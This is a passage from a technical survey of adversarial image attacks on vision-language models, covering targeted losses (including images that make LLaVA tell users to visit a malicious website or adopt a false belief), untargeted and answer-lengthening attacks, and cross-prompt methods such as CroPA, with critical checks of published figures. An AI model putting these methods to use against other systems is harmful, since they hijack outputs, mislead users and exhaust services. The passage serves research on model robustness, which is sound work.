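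### The first attacks on large models

Attacks moved from captioning models to large vision-language models in 2023 without needing a new loss. Those models are now several generations old, so results on them are mainly of historical interest.

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They minimized the teacher-forced loss using projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, and counted an attack as successful when the output contained the exact target. The results after 500 steps, with no example images in the prompt, were as follows.

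| Target caption | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The second target is twice as long, and the attack almost always failed to produce it at the smaller budget. Length is probably not the only reason, because the two sentences also differ in how likely a captioner is to write them. OpenFlamingo can take example images along with the one it describes, and the attack succeeded more often when it perturbed those as well. With four examples and a budget of 1/255, the success rate for the password caption was 53% when only the main image was perturbed and 86% when all five images were.

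Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, used the same loss on a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. An image optimized for one question often fails under another, so they summed the loss over many user instructions. The target was one fixed sentence telling the user to download a guide from a malicious website. After the search, they rounded the pixels to whole numbers and tested the image on 1,000 instructions not used in the search. They counted only exact matches to the target sentence as successes, because a garbled web address is useless to an attacker. The success rate reached 100% under the looser limits on the perturbation, but they found no working image under the tightest pixel limit they tried.

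They also changed what counts as the target. Suppose the attacker wants the model to behave as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. No single sentence captures that, and for most questions the right answer would not change at all. So Bailey and colleagues first gave the model a written instruction to believe the false claim, and recorded its probabilities p* for every possible next token. They then looked for an image that reproduces those probabilities without the instruction:

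L_soft = −Σₜ Σᵢ p*ₜ(i) log pₜ(i)

The ordinary target loss is the special case in which the target distribution p* puts all its probability on one token. A p* spread over many tokens gives more information per example, because a belief about the Eiffel Tower may shift the probabilities slightly even where the most likely word stays the same.

In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues still used the plain loss on current models as the baseline for their own attack, which matches visual tokens and does not use the output text.

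### VMA and the reported failure of the plain method

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025 version), Wang, Wang and colleagues try to make a model write any given sentence, whatever the image and prompt. In one example, the photograph shows pasta boiling on a stove and the prompt asks for a brief caption, but all four models answer "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together."

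They report that ordinary projected gradient descent failed on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and images. They think the probability of a whole sentence is much harder to optimize than a classifier's output because it combines many successive predictions. Small errors at each step add up, the search gets stuck in local optima, and the projection back into the perturbation budget makes the gradient change abruptly.

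Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack, VMA for short, changes two things. It replaces the simple sign step with Adam, a standard optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. And it removes the projection by a change of variables. For each pixel value, let x_low be the lowest value that the budget and the valid range allow, and x_high the highest. The attack searches over an unrestricted number z and computes the pixel from it:

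x_adv = x_low + σ(z) · (x_high − x_low), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Since σ(z) always lies between 0 and 1, the pixel stays within its permitted interval and no step needs correcting. Show-and-Fool had used the hyperbolic tangent in a similar way to keep pixels within the valid range.

An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper describes a test of 500 cases, which combine 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target texts. The conference version uses the same combinations for its main analysis. The success rate for a given model and prompt was 83–100% on LLaVA, 85–91% on Qwen2-VL, and 78–96% on both Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL.

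These figures call for some caution. The rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts (96, 93, 78 and 92), which may be chance but could also be a copying error. It is also unclear how strict the test was. The conference version says string matching suits this task, but the earlier version, which reports the same figures, uses GPT-4o to decide whether the target text has "manipulated" the response. A judge with that instruction could accept an output that differs from the target by several words.

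Other results make it hard to accept the plain method's failure as a general finding. Schlarmann and Hein got exact captions from OpenFlamingo at a budget of 1/255, and Bailey and colleagues got exact sentences from another version of LLaVA. VMA's own ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one at a time, also supports this doubt. On Phi-3, the attack succeeded in 96% of cases with both changes, 88% with only the new optimizer, 79% with only the change of variables, and 71% with neither. The average number of steps rose from 26 to 104. The additions help a lot, especially the optimizer, but the attack still works most of the time without them.

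The plain attack on LLaVA may have stopped too early or taken steps of the wrong size. Schlarmann and Hein had no success after ten steps, and VMA's own success rate on Phi-3 ranged from 10% to 91% when only the learning rate changed.

Another possible cause is that Wang and colleagues write their objective as the probability of the target text, not its logarithm. In exact arithmetic, this makes no difference to projected gradient descent, because both gradients have the same signs, but rounding on a computer can change the result. If twenty target tokens each start with a probability of one in a million, their product is 10⁻¹²⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving no gradient to follow. Most code avoids this by adding up logarithms instead.

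Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the task gets harder as the target gets longer and that their images transfer poorly between models.

### Are images easier to perturb than text?

Wang and colleagues also claim to have proved that these models are more sensitive to changes in the image than in the prompt, which would help explain why such a small perturbation can determine a whole sentence.

The proof uses certified radii. Take a model that averages its prediction over many noisy copies of the input. Its certified radius is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted token. Let p_A be the probability of the top token under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The two radii are

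r_image = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

r_text = max{ (1/2ω) · log(p_A/p_B), −(1/ω) · log(1 − p_A + p_B) }

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to the image, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and ω is a parameter between 0 and 1 of the staircase-shaped noise added to the text. Wang and colleagues argue that r_image is always the smaller of the two, and that images therefore offer less protection.

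But which radius is smaller depends on the noise. With p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, which the proof allows, r_image is 0.84σ and r_text is 0.92/ω. If σ and ω are both 1, the image radius is smaller, as claimed. If σ is 2 and ω is still 1, the image radius is 1.68 and the text radius is smaller. The proof assumes perturbations of "the same level" without defining a common scale for the two kinds of noise. It also relies on what happens as p_A approaches 1, although it restricts p_A to at most 0.9.

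The radii also measure distance in different spaces, one for changes to pixels and the other for changes to the vectors that represent words. To connect them, the proof assumes that the encoder can magnify a change by a factor of at least 1, and concludes that it generally does. This doesn't follow, because the factor is only an upper limit and the encoder may not magnify a given change.

Even a correct comparison would not establish the claim. A certified radius is a guarantee for the averaged model, whereas VMA attacks an ordinary one, and a smaller guarantee doesn't mean that an attack is easier to find. In a supporting experiment, Wang and colleagues found that random noise on the image shifted the output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. But synonyms preserve meaning by design, and there is no obvious way to decide how much noise is equivalent to replacing one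 word.

Bailey and colleagues compared their images with a leading text attack, which appends 32 optimized tokens to the user's prompt, and found that the text attack did worse on the same model. This supports only the claim that attackers can currently find effective images more easily than effective text. An attacker can adjust pixels in tiny steps along a gradient but has to swap one whole token for another, so a better search method for text could narrow the gap.

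### Why a low loss may not survive free generation

When the loss is low but the output is wrong, either some target token did not rank first under teacher forcing, the model sampled its tokens, or the input during generation differed from the one used to compute the loss.

The average loss over a target's tokens can be low even when one token ranks below a rival. Suppose a target has 20 tokens. The first, "A", has a probability of 0.10 because the model gives "The" a much higher probability, and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.99. The average loss per token is only 0.12, but the model opens with "The". The other 19 probabilities apply only after an "A", which the model never writes. If the weak token came last instead, the average loss would be the same, but the user would read the first 19 tokens of the target.

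When the model samples its output, it may not write the target text even if each target token is the most likely one at its position. For example, if the target has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the average loss per token is 0.11, but the model writes the complete text only 12% of the time.

Saving the image rounds the pixels, the user may ask another question, and the software may wrap the question in different formatting. Each of these differences in the input changes the probabilities that the attacker computed.

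In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the gap between an attack's loss and the text the model generates. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." in response to 200 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They describe attacks that brought the loss close to zero while the model still described the photograph correctly, and they conclude that the model's language component overrides the corrupted image.

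Their counts show a smaller effect than that description suggests. On 153 photographs, the loss never fell below their threshold of 0.5, so those attacks failed to reduce the loss enough. On the other 47 it did, and the model mentioned the coconut in 38 of them. The loss was low and the coconut missing from the answer for only nine photographs.

Arokiaraj and colleagues trace the failure to a single step. They report that after the word "A", the token for "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th out of 152,064 on all 200 photographs, with and without the perturbation, and they call this rank a constant of the architecture. But the token can't have had this rank in the same context that produced the low loss. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so it adds at least log 3,488 ≈ 8.16 to the total loss. Averaged over the three target tokens, the loss is at least 2.72, even if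 the model predicts the other two with certainty.

The two measurements must therefore come from different inputs. The experiment had two stages, and the 0.5 threshold applied to the first, which ran without a text prompt. The rank was identical for 200 different photographs, which also suggests that the image did not affect that measurement, perhaps because of a bug in the code. The nine photographs may then be an ordinary case of a perturbation that worked in the setting where the researchers computed it and failed when the prompt changed.

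## Losses that push the text away from the clean answer

Jain and colleagues define the goal of an untargeted attack, which has no target text, as making the model's output as dissimilar as possible from the true output. This leaves open how to measure dissimilarity. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the image, so attackers use the next-token probabilities. They can raise the cross-entropy of a reference text, the KL divergence from the probabilities for the clean image, or the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

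### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and entropy

The cross-entropy attack raises the teacher-forced loss L on a reference text y, either a human caption or the model's own answer to the clean image:

maximize L(y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo's captions this way. At a budget of 4/255, the CIDEr score fell below that of randomly permuted captions. A caption written for another photograph probably still shares stock phrases such as "a man in a" with the human captions, so the attack seems to have damaged even those phrases. When they set the smallest 40% of the pixel changes to zero, the score still fell to 25.0 at 1/255 and to 3.7 at 4/255.

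*LAMP* (2026) uses a variant for multiple-choice questions, where the listed options form a fixed set of possible answers, like a classifier's labels. The attack lowers the probability of the correct option and raises that of the wrong ones, and it adds losses on the model's hidden states and attention.

KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution with the clean one, and not just the probability of one token. Write p for the clean probabilities and q for the probabilities after the attack:

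D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Apart from a constant, the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs is the soft-target loss that Bailey and colleagues lowered to make an image reproduce given probabilities. An untargeted attacker raises it. Defenders have used the same quantity since at least 2020. The survey *Vision-and-Language Pretraining* (2022) describes VILLA, a training method that keeps this divergence small. Other work, such as *PEAR* (2026), compares the probabilities with and without the image to estimate how much a token depends on it.

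Entropy involves only the attacked distribution:

H(q) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

The entropy H(q) is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens are equally likely. Some papers write the entropy loss as a KL divergence from the uniform distribution U, which is equivalent because D(q ‖ U) = log V − H(q).

Cross-entropy requires a reference text. KL divergence requires the model's probabilities on the clean image but no human caption, and entropy requires neither. Entropy is therefore convenient for an attacker who has images without captions, but nothing in the loss refers to what the image shows.

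### One example, three rankings

Suppose the model is about to name the animal in the dog photograph and only four words are possible. All the probabilities are invented.

| Image | dog | puppy | cat | sofa | Cross-entropy on "dog" | KL from clean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Moved to "puppy" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
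| Moved to "cat" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 1.39 |

Only the move to "cat" is a clear success for the attacker. Cross-entropy can't distinguish it from the move to "puppy", because "dog" has a probability of 0.20 in both. Entropy ranks the uniform distribution first and scores both moves the same as the clean image, since they only reorder the same four probabilities. KL divergence ranks "cat" first, but not because of what the words mean. On the clean image, the model gave "puppy" a probability of 0.20 and "cat" only 0.05, so a high probability for "cat" is a bigger change. If those two probabilities had been swapped, KL divergence would have ranked "puppy" first. KL divergence also gives "sofa" the same score as "cat".

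None of the three losses includes the information that a puppy is a dog. An attacker could include it by adding the probabilities of the two words and raising the cross-entropy of "dog or puppy". That loss would be 0.11 for the move to "puppy", 1.39 for the move to "cat" and 0.69 for the uniform distribution, which is the order the attacker would want. But the attacker would have to list the correct wordings, which is impractical for whole sentences.

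KL divergence can also be high when an image makes the model more certain of the right answer. If the model assigns 0.97 to "dog" and 0.01 to each of the others, the divergence from the clean probabilities is 0.53, slightly more than for the uniform distribution. Maximizing KL divergence can therefore move the model away from the clean distribution without changing its answer. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which maximizes KL divergence to attack text-only models, makes the related point that different probabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a different output.

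The losses also differ in their initial search direction. The next table shows how each loss would change the four logits in a small step from the clean image if the attacker could adjust the logits directly.

| Loss to raise | dog | puppy | cat | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on "dog" | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| KL from clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | −0.36 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

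Maximising cross-entropy raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the first step raises "puppy" four times as much as "cat". The most likely alternative to a correct word will often be another correct word, which doesn't help an untargeted attack. Real attackers control pixels, not logits, so the image may not allow exactly this step, but the loss still pushes in that direction.

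The row of zeros for KL divergence isn't a rounding effect. At the clean image p and q are equal, the divergence is at its minimum, and a minimum has no slope. The derivation by Zhang, Jin and colleagues shows the same thing for inputs. For a small change d to the input,

D ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction of change. The formula has no term in d alone, so the gradient at d = 0 vanishes. Projected gradient descent on this loss has to start from a random point within the budget, because from the clean image it would not move at all.

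Cross-entropy has the opposite problem later in the search. The push on a reference token has strength 1 − p, which grows as the token becomes less likely, so the search keeps working on words it has already removed. The loss also has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of one "A" from 0.5 to one in a million adds 13.1 to the loss, while lowering five content words from 0.7 to 0.2 each adds only 6.3 in total. KL divergence can also grow without limit. Entropy can't exceed log V at any position, so once the distribution at one position is flat, the search can only make gains at other positions. A cut-off like the κ in Chen and colleagues' margin loss would put a similar limit on cross-entropy.

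### Which prefix each token is scored on

At the first position of the answer, the text context is the question for both the clean and attacked images. At later positions, the attacker has to choose which preceding answer tokens to supply.

Suppose the model writes "A dog is lying on the steps" for the clean image and "A small cat sits in a garden" for the perturbed one. With teacher forcing on the clean answer, the software supplies "A dog is" for both images and reads the probability of "lying". But the attacked answer differs from the second word on, so the later loss terms score text that the user will never see. The supplied text also contains "dog", so the language model can continue sensibly from that alone, however badly the attack has damaged the visual tokens. This may keep the later terms low.

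The alternative is to score each position on the attacked model's own output. Entropy works well here because it requires only the attacked image and the preceding text. KL divergence also works if the software runs the model on the clean image with the same prefix, "A small cat". The clean probabilities then show how the model would continue a description it would have been unlikely to start. A reference text is no longer suitable, because its third word, "is", would be scored after "A small".

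Using the model's own output takes more compute. Each step of the attack may change the text, so the attacker has to generate it again, token by token. The gradient also treats the current tokens as fixed. If a small change to the image would turn "dog" into "cat", the gradient includes the shift in probability at that position but not the effect of the new word on the rest of the sentence.

For KL divergence, the choice of prefix goes together with the direction of comparison. Let P and Q be the clean and attacked distributions over whole answers. Then

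D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ], averaged over prefixes drawn from P

Let P be the model's distribution over answers for the clean input and Q its distribution for the attacked input. The divergence D(P‖Q) should be computed on answer prefixes sampled from P, and D(Q‖P) on prefixes sampled from Q. An attacker who pairs a divergence with the other's prefixes can still get a usable loss, but it no longer measures how far apart P and Q are.

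### Confusing the first token

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, avoided the choice by scoring entropy at the first position only. They see the attack partly as a defence, since a website could display such an image to stop AI agents from operating on its pages.

One attack aims to raise the next-token entropy of four small open models at once, two from the Qwen family and two versions of LLaVA, with a single perturbation to a screenshot of a web page. The loss uses the next-token distribution at the end of a fixed prompt, before the model has written anything. It converts the 50 highest logits into probabilities, computes their entropy and averages the result over the models. The attack transferred less well with only the top five logits, and the optimization became unstable with the full vocabulary. Using 50 logits for every model also makes the entropies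 comparable across different vocabulary sizes, since each has the same maximum of log 50, or about 3.9.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki divide the entropy under attack by the entropy for the clean screenshot or for random noise of the same size, whichever is higher. Without a limit on pixel changes, the attack raised entropy 5.1-fold on average. At ε = 0.01, a limit of about 2.5 steps out of 255, the increase was 2.3-fold and ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold across models.

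The result without a limit is hard to interpret, because the attacker can replace the entire screenshot, which may leave nothing to describe correctly. However, random noise raised the entropy only slightly or not at all, so making the image unreadable is not enough to produce the effect.

At the small budget, the absolute entropy matters more than the ratio. Clean entropy was below 0.6 in all four models, so a 2.3-fold rise brings the average to roughly 1.4 at most, which is the entropy of four equally likely tokens. If those tokens were "The", "This", "A" and "An", each could begin an accurate description of the page. A flat distribution over first words may therefore mean that the model is no longer using the image, or only that the attack has made several ways of starting the same sentence equally likely.

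The generated text is better evidence. Hoscilowicz and Janicki sort what they saw into five kinds of failure:

- Blindness: the model states that it can't see or process an image.
- Subtle: it gets the general subject right, but the description is wrong or uninformative.
- Language switch: it changes to a non-English script without being asked.
- Delusional: it confidently describes objects that aren't there.
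- Collapse: the text loses all coherence and falls into repetition.

Collapse usually came with the highest entropy, and the subtle and delusional failures came with smaller increases. The loss is therefore not a good guide to harm, because a user will notice a collapse at once but may accept a fluent description of something that isn't there. The categories are only illustrative, as the paper doesn't count how often each occurred.

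The attack optimizes only the first token of the response to one prompt. The loss doesn't cover other prompts, such as "What does the headline say?", or later tokens, although a perturbation that disturbs the visual tokens will usually affect later words too. Transfer to open models was also weak. When Hoscilowicz and Janicki computed the perturbation on two models of one family and tested it on a model from another family, entropy rose by a factor of 1.65 at best without a pixel limit and by about 1.1 at ε = 0.01.

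### Attacking a fifth of the tokens

An attacker can try to disturb the whole answer by raising the entropy at every position. *Few Tokens Matter* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of this effort is wasted. It finds that the roughly 20% of tokens with the highest entropy account for a disproportionate share of the attack's effect.

The selection starts from the model's own uncertainty. At each position of an answer with n tokens, compute the entropy Hₜ, then keep the set S of positions where it is highest. The two kinds of attack then raise, in simplified form,

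all positions: (1/n) Σₜ Hₜ

selected positions: (1/|S|) Σ Hₜ over t in S

Take the ten-word caption "A brown dog is lying on some sunlit stone steps", with these invented entropies:

| A | brown | dog | is | lying | on | some | sunlit | stone | steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A fifth of ten is two, so the attack targets only "brown" and "sunlit". It leaves out "dog", probably the word the user cares about most, because the model already gives it a high probability after "A brown".

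This can still change the animal. If the model opens with "A striped" instead of "A brown", "cat" becomes a more natural next word. Research on text-only reasoning supports the idea that a few uncertain positions steer what follows. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls positions above an entropy threshold decision points and cites earlier work in which they acted as forks between lines of reasoning. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) uses entropy-guided image perturbations to train models, not to attack them. It leaves out the most uncertain tokens of successful answers, since perturbing them could destabilize a correct line of reasoning. But captions involve less reasoning, and many of their forks are only matters of style, such as whether the steps are "sunlit" or "wide", which make little difference to the rest of the sentence.

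He and colleagues report that attacking only the selected positions degrades the meaning of the output about as much as attacking all of them. Part of this follows from the formula for entropy. When an attacker raises the entropy at one position, the push on the logit of token i is

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ (log pᵢ + H)

For "dog" at a probability of 0.70, as in the four-word example, this comes to −0.36. If the model gives "dog" 0.999 and splits the rest evenly among the other three words, it is −0.008, about 45 times weaker. The entropy loss has almost no gradient where the model is nearly certain. An attack on all positions therefore gets most of its early gradient from the uncertain ones, and dropping the others should change little. This argument does not apply to cross-entropy attacks, or to a margin loss aimed directly at the confident "dog". By itself, the comparison shows that the uncertain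 tokens are enough for an entropy attack, but it leaves open whether other attacks could change the confident ones.

The gain from selecting tokens is smaller than the first version of the paper suggested. That version's abstract says that the selective attack matches the global one with "substantially smaller budgets". A later version, retitled *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), says only that the attack optimizes fewer decoding positions. That is a weaker claim, because a loss with fewer terms doesn't imply a smaller change to the image, and it doesn't save much computation when a single teacher-forced pass gives the logits at every position.

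Both versions report attack success rates of 93–95%, the later one on three open models. These rates depend heavily on how success is defined. If any change to the text counted, almost every loss in this section would look effective. He and colleagues also find that similar vulnerable tokens recur in models of different design, so they collect these tokens in a reusable bank. They report that some of the altered outputs were harmful as well as wrong.

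### Making the answer longer

An attacker may only want the model to write a long answer, regardless of content. Long answers take more time and energy and can slow down a service for other users.

Let eₜ be the probability of the end token at position t. Under sampling, the chance that the answer runs past n tokens is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

Lowering the probability of the end token makes answers longer. If that probability is 0.1 at every position, answers average ten tokens, and at 0.005 they average 200. The obvious loss to minimize is therefore the end token's average probability over all positions of the generated answer, and *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss.

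They argue that this alone isn't enough, because if the words stay the same, the sentence still reaches its natural end and the language model has little to add. So they also raise the entropy at every position and add a diversity loss that pushes the hidden states of the generated tokens apart. On the older model BLIP-2, with a budget of 8/255, the average lengths on MSCOCO photographs were as follows.

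| Losses used | Average length |
|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 8.8 |
| End token | 119.5 |
| Entropy | 139.5 |
| Diversity | 104.0 |
| End token and entropy | 178.0 |
| All three | 226.7 |

Surprisingly, raising entropy lengthened the answers more than suppressing the end token did. This is probably because the end token is close to certain where a caption naturally stops, so flattening the distribution there also makes that token less likely. The entropy loss would then delay the end of the answer, much as the end-token loss does, while also scrambling the wording.

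The longer captions were also less accurate. On the clean photographs, 12% of the objects BLIP-2 mentioned weren't in the picture, and the full attack raised this to 52%. A loss that only targets length and uncertainty therefore also damages the meaning, because the model fills the extra space with objects that aren't in the picture.

The average end-token probability can also be misleading. If the probability is zero at 49 positions and 0.9 at one more, after a full stop, the average is only 0.018, but the answer will almost certainly stop there. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often the end token follows each part of speech and weights each position accordingly. The end token is much more likely after punctuation than after an adjective, for example. The attack also adds a loss that shrinks the hidden states, which encourages the model to repeat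 itself.

On MSCOCO photographs, the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B grew from 67 tokens to 1,020, just short of the 1,024-token limit. Gao and colleagues' method lengthened them to only 395 tokens. The gap was smaller on InternVL3-8B, where the answers reached 554 tokens, compared with 362 for Gao and colleagues' method.

A breakdown on 100 photographs suggests that the new components explain little of this. Suppressing the end token with equal weights at every position produced 844 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL-3B by itself. Adding the part-of-speech weights raised this to 927, adding the repetition loss raised it to 964, and changing the optimizer raised it to the full 1,024. Gao and colleagues' method also suppresses the end token with equal weights, but it produced only 328 tokens on the same photographs. Its entropy and diversity losses seem to have shortened the output on this model, although they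 had helped on BLIP-2.

The decoding rule may account for the difference. Gao and colleagues sampled their outputs, whereas Fu and colleagues used greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, a model that starts to loop has no random sampling to break the loop. Repetition then easily produces a long answer, and a loss that rewards variety discourages that repetition. The two methods also ran for different numbers of steps in their original tests, so the comparison isn't decisive.

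*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computes an end-token loss on the input positions, before the model has generated anything. The weights decrease along the sequence, so the last position counts least, although it is the only one whose probabilities the model uses to choose a token. The attack still made Qwen2.5-VL-7B take 4.6 times as long at a budget of 8/255. But it also expanded the user's prompt to as many as 200 words, so this figure can't be compared with those for attacks on the image alone.

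The most recent lengthening attack, *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses only the length of the returned answer, not a loss on probabilities. It alters patches covering up to 5% of the picture, keeps and recombines the patterns that give the longest answers, and then reduces the pixel changes as far as it can while the answers stay long. On four open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, the time per answer rose by 48% to 293%. The attack caps the altered area rather than the change to each pixel, so the perturbation may be easier to see than one at 8/255.

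Xing and colleagues score the text the model actually returns, so they don't have to choose a prefix, and the loss can't be low when the answer hasn't changed. But they can't use gradients and have to query the model again for every candidate image. The approach suits attacks on output length, because a program can count it. An attacker who wanted a wrong answer would need a way to score how wrong each returned text was.

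## Making one image work across many questions

An attacker who puts an altered image on a website doesn't know what users will ask about it. The losses in the previous sections are mostly for one known question, and an image computed for one question often fails on others.

### Why the loss depends on the question

The teacher-forced loss on a chosen text y* and its gradient depend on both the question q and the image x + δ. An attack optimized for one question can therefore fail on another. This problem doesn't arise with a classifier, which always answers the same question.

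For a small perturbation, the target's lead over its strongest rival changes roughly in proportion to δ:

lead_q(δ) ≈ lead_q(0) + g_q · δ

where g_q is the gradient of the lead for question q. Suppose an image has only three pixel values, and the gradients are (3, −1, 2) for question A and (2, 3, −1) for question B, both invented. The best perturbation for A moves the three values by +ε, −ε and +ε. That raises the lead by 6ε on A but lowers it by 2ε on B. Moving all three values up would raise the lead by 4ε on both questions, but a search that uses only question A won't find this.

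*Attention Hijacking* reports that changing the question sharply reduced the success of the plain targeted attack on InternVL-2.5. At a budget of 16/255, the attack produced the exact target reply 93% of the time with the question used in the search, 34% of the time when the question was reworded, and 3.5% of the time when it was unrelated.

### CroPA and its learned prompts

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1000 Lies*, made this problem a subject of its own under the name "cross-prompt adversarial transferability". The simplest remedy is to add up the loss over k prompts, as Bailey and colleagues had done in 2023:

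minimize over δ: Σᵢ L(y* | x + δ, qᵢ)

In the three-pixel example, the two gradients add up to (5, 2, 1). All three entries are positive, so the search now finds the perturbation that works on both questions.

The Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, adds a second perturbation δₜ to the vectors that represent the words of the prompt:

min over δ, max over δₜ: L(y* | x + δ, q + δₜ)

The inner maximization looks for a version of the prompt on which the target reply is unlikely. The outer minimization changes the image until the reply is likely again even on that prompt. In practice the two alternate:

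1. Pick one of the prompts at random and add its current δₜ.
2. Compute the loss on the target reply.
3. Move the pixels one step in the direction that lowers the loss, and pull them back into the budget.
4. After every few image steps, move δₜ one step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat, then discard every δₜ and keep only the image.

The published pseudocode leaves δₜ, the learned prompt change, out of both gradient formulas. This must be a mistake, because the accompanying text includes δₜ, and without it the prompt change would never affect the image. In the untargeted version the roles are reversed, so the image change raises the loss on the clean answer and the prompt change lowers it.

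Luo and colleagues tested the attack on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with a budget of 16/255. The target was "unknown", which they chose because models seldom give it as an answer. Only an exact match counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts used in the search | OpenFlamingo, summed loss | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, summed loss | BLIP-2, CroPA |
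|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

With the summed loss, using more than ten prompts doesn't help, while CroPA still gains a little, mostly on BLIP-2. The summed loss likely plateaus in part because ten gradients already give a good estimate of the direction the prompts share, so more prompts barely change the sum. CroPA's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. On OpenFlamingo at 8/255, CroPA led the summed loss by only 45% to 39%.

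Luo and colleagues attribute CroPA's advantage to its learned prompts covering a wider range than ordinary prompts. In a two-dimensional plot of the prompt vectors, the learned prompts spread over a wider area than a second set of ordinary prompts. But the plotting method, t-SNE, doesn't preserve distances or areas. They also found that every changed word vector was still closer to its original word than to any other, so the learned prompts are slightly distorted versions of the original questions. A more accurate explanation may be that CroPA makes the attack robust to the worst small change around each prompt, and that this robustness happens to carry over to other prompts.

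The averages combine very different results for different types of prompt. With ten prompts on OpenFlamingo, CroPA produced "unknown" for 98% of questions about the particular photograph but for only 34% of caption requests. Captions were easier to attack in the untargeted setting, where any change to the text counts. An image computed with one prompt changed 76% of captions but only 48% of answers to general questions. This is probably because a caption has many words that could change, while a one-word reply is easier to force when the model would have given a short answer anyway.

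The perturbations hardly worked outside the model and image they were computed for. Their success rate was near zero on new images and on models with a substantially different architecture. Between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which are closely related, it was 8% in one direction and 6% in the other.

### What the reproduction confirmed and changed

In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reran the original code and confirmed the main results. On OpenFlamingo with the target "unknown", they measured success rates of 77% for CroPA, 61% for the summed loss and 29% for a single prompt. CroPA also did best with other target texts and numbers of prompts.

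Two results were less stable than the original paper suggests. Overall success rose with the number of search steps, but success on individual kinds of prompt went up and down. When Mittal and colleagues added two example images to the input, CroPA's success on caption requests fell from 42% to 3%. Luo and colleagues had reported a smaller drop, from 34% to 26%.

The reproduction also lists the decoding settings, which favour short outputs and stop the model after five tokens. These settings probably make it easier to get the model to produce a one-word target. A chat assistant would normally be allowed a much longer reply.

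Mittal and colleagues then tried to improve CroPA, first by changing where the search starts. They use an image generator to draw a picture of the target text, then begin the search from a perturbation that moves the photograph's encoder output towards the picture's. They report that this raised success on BLIP-2 with the target "unknown" from 77% to 90%. However, the 77% baseline probably comes from the wrong model, because the baseline figures for this target are identical to four decimal places in their BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo tables. Luo and colleagues had measured 86% for CroPA on BLIP-2, which would make the gain about four points.

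A second change adds a loss on the image encoder's value vectors, which carry content between patches during attention. For one target word on BLIP-2, this raised the success rate from 84% to 97%.

The reproduction's transfer figures are much higher than the original ones, but the two aren't directly comparable because they use different definitions of success. Mittal and colleagues report 51% for CroPA images computed on BLIP-2 and tested on InstructBLIP, where Luo and colleagues found 8%. Mittal and colleagues counted any failure to give the right output, while Luo and colleagues counted only the exact word "unknown". The broader definition also applies to the reproduction's results on new images, where success was 44%, or 71% when the search blended several photographs. These two figures are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from any point in the search.

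### Placing the target words in the context

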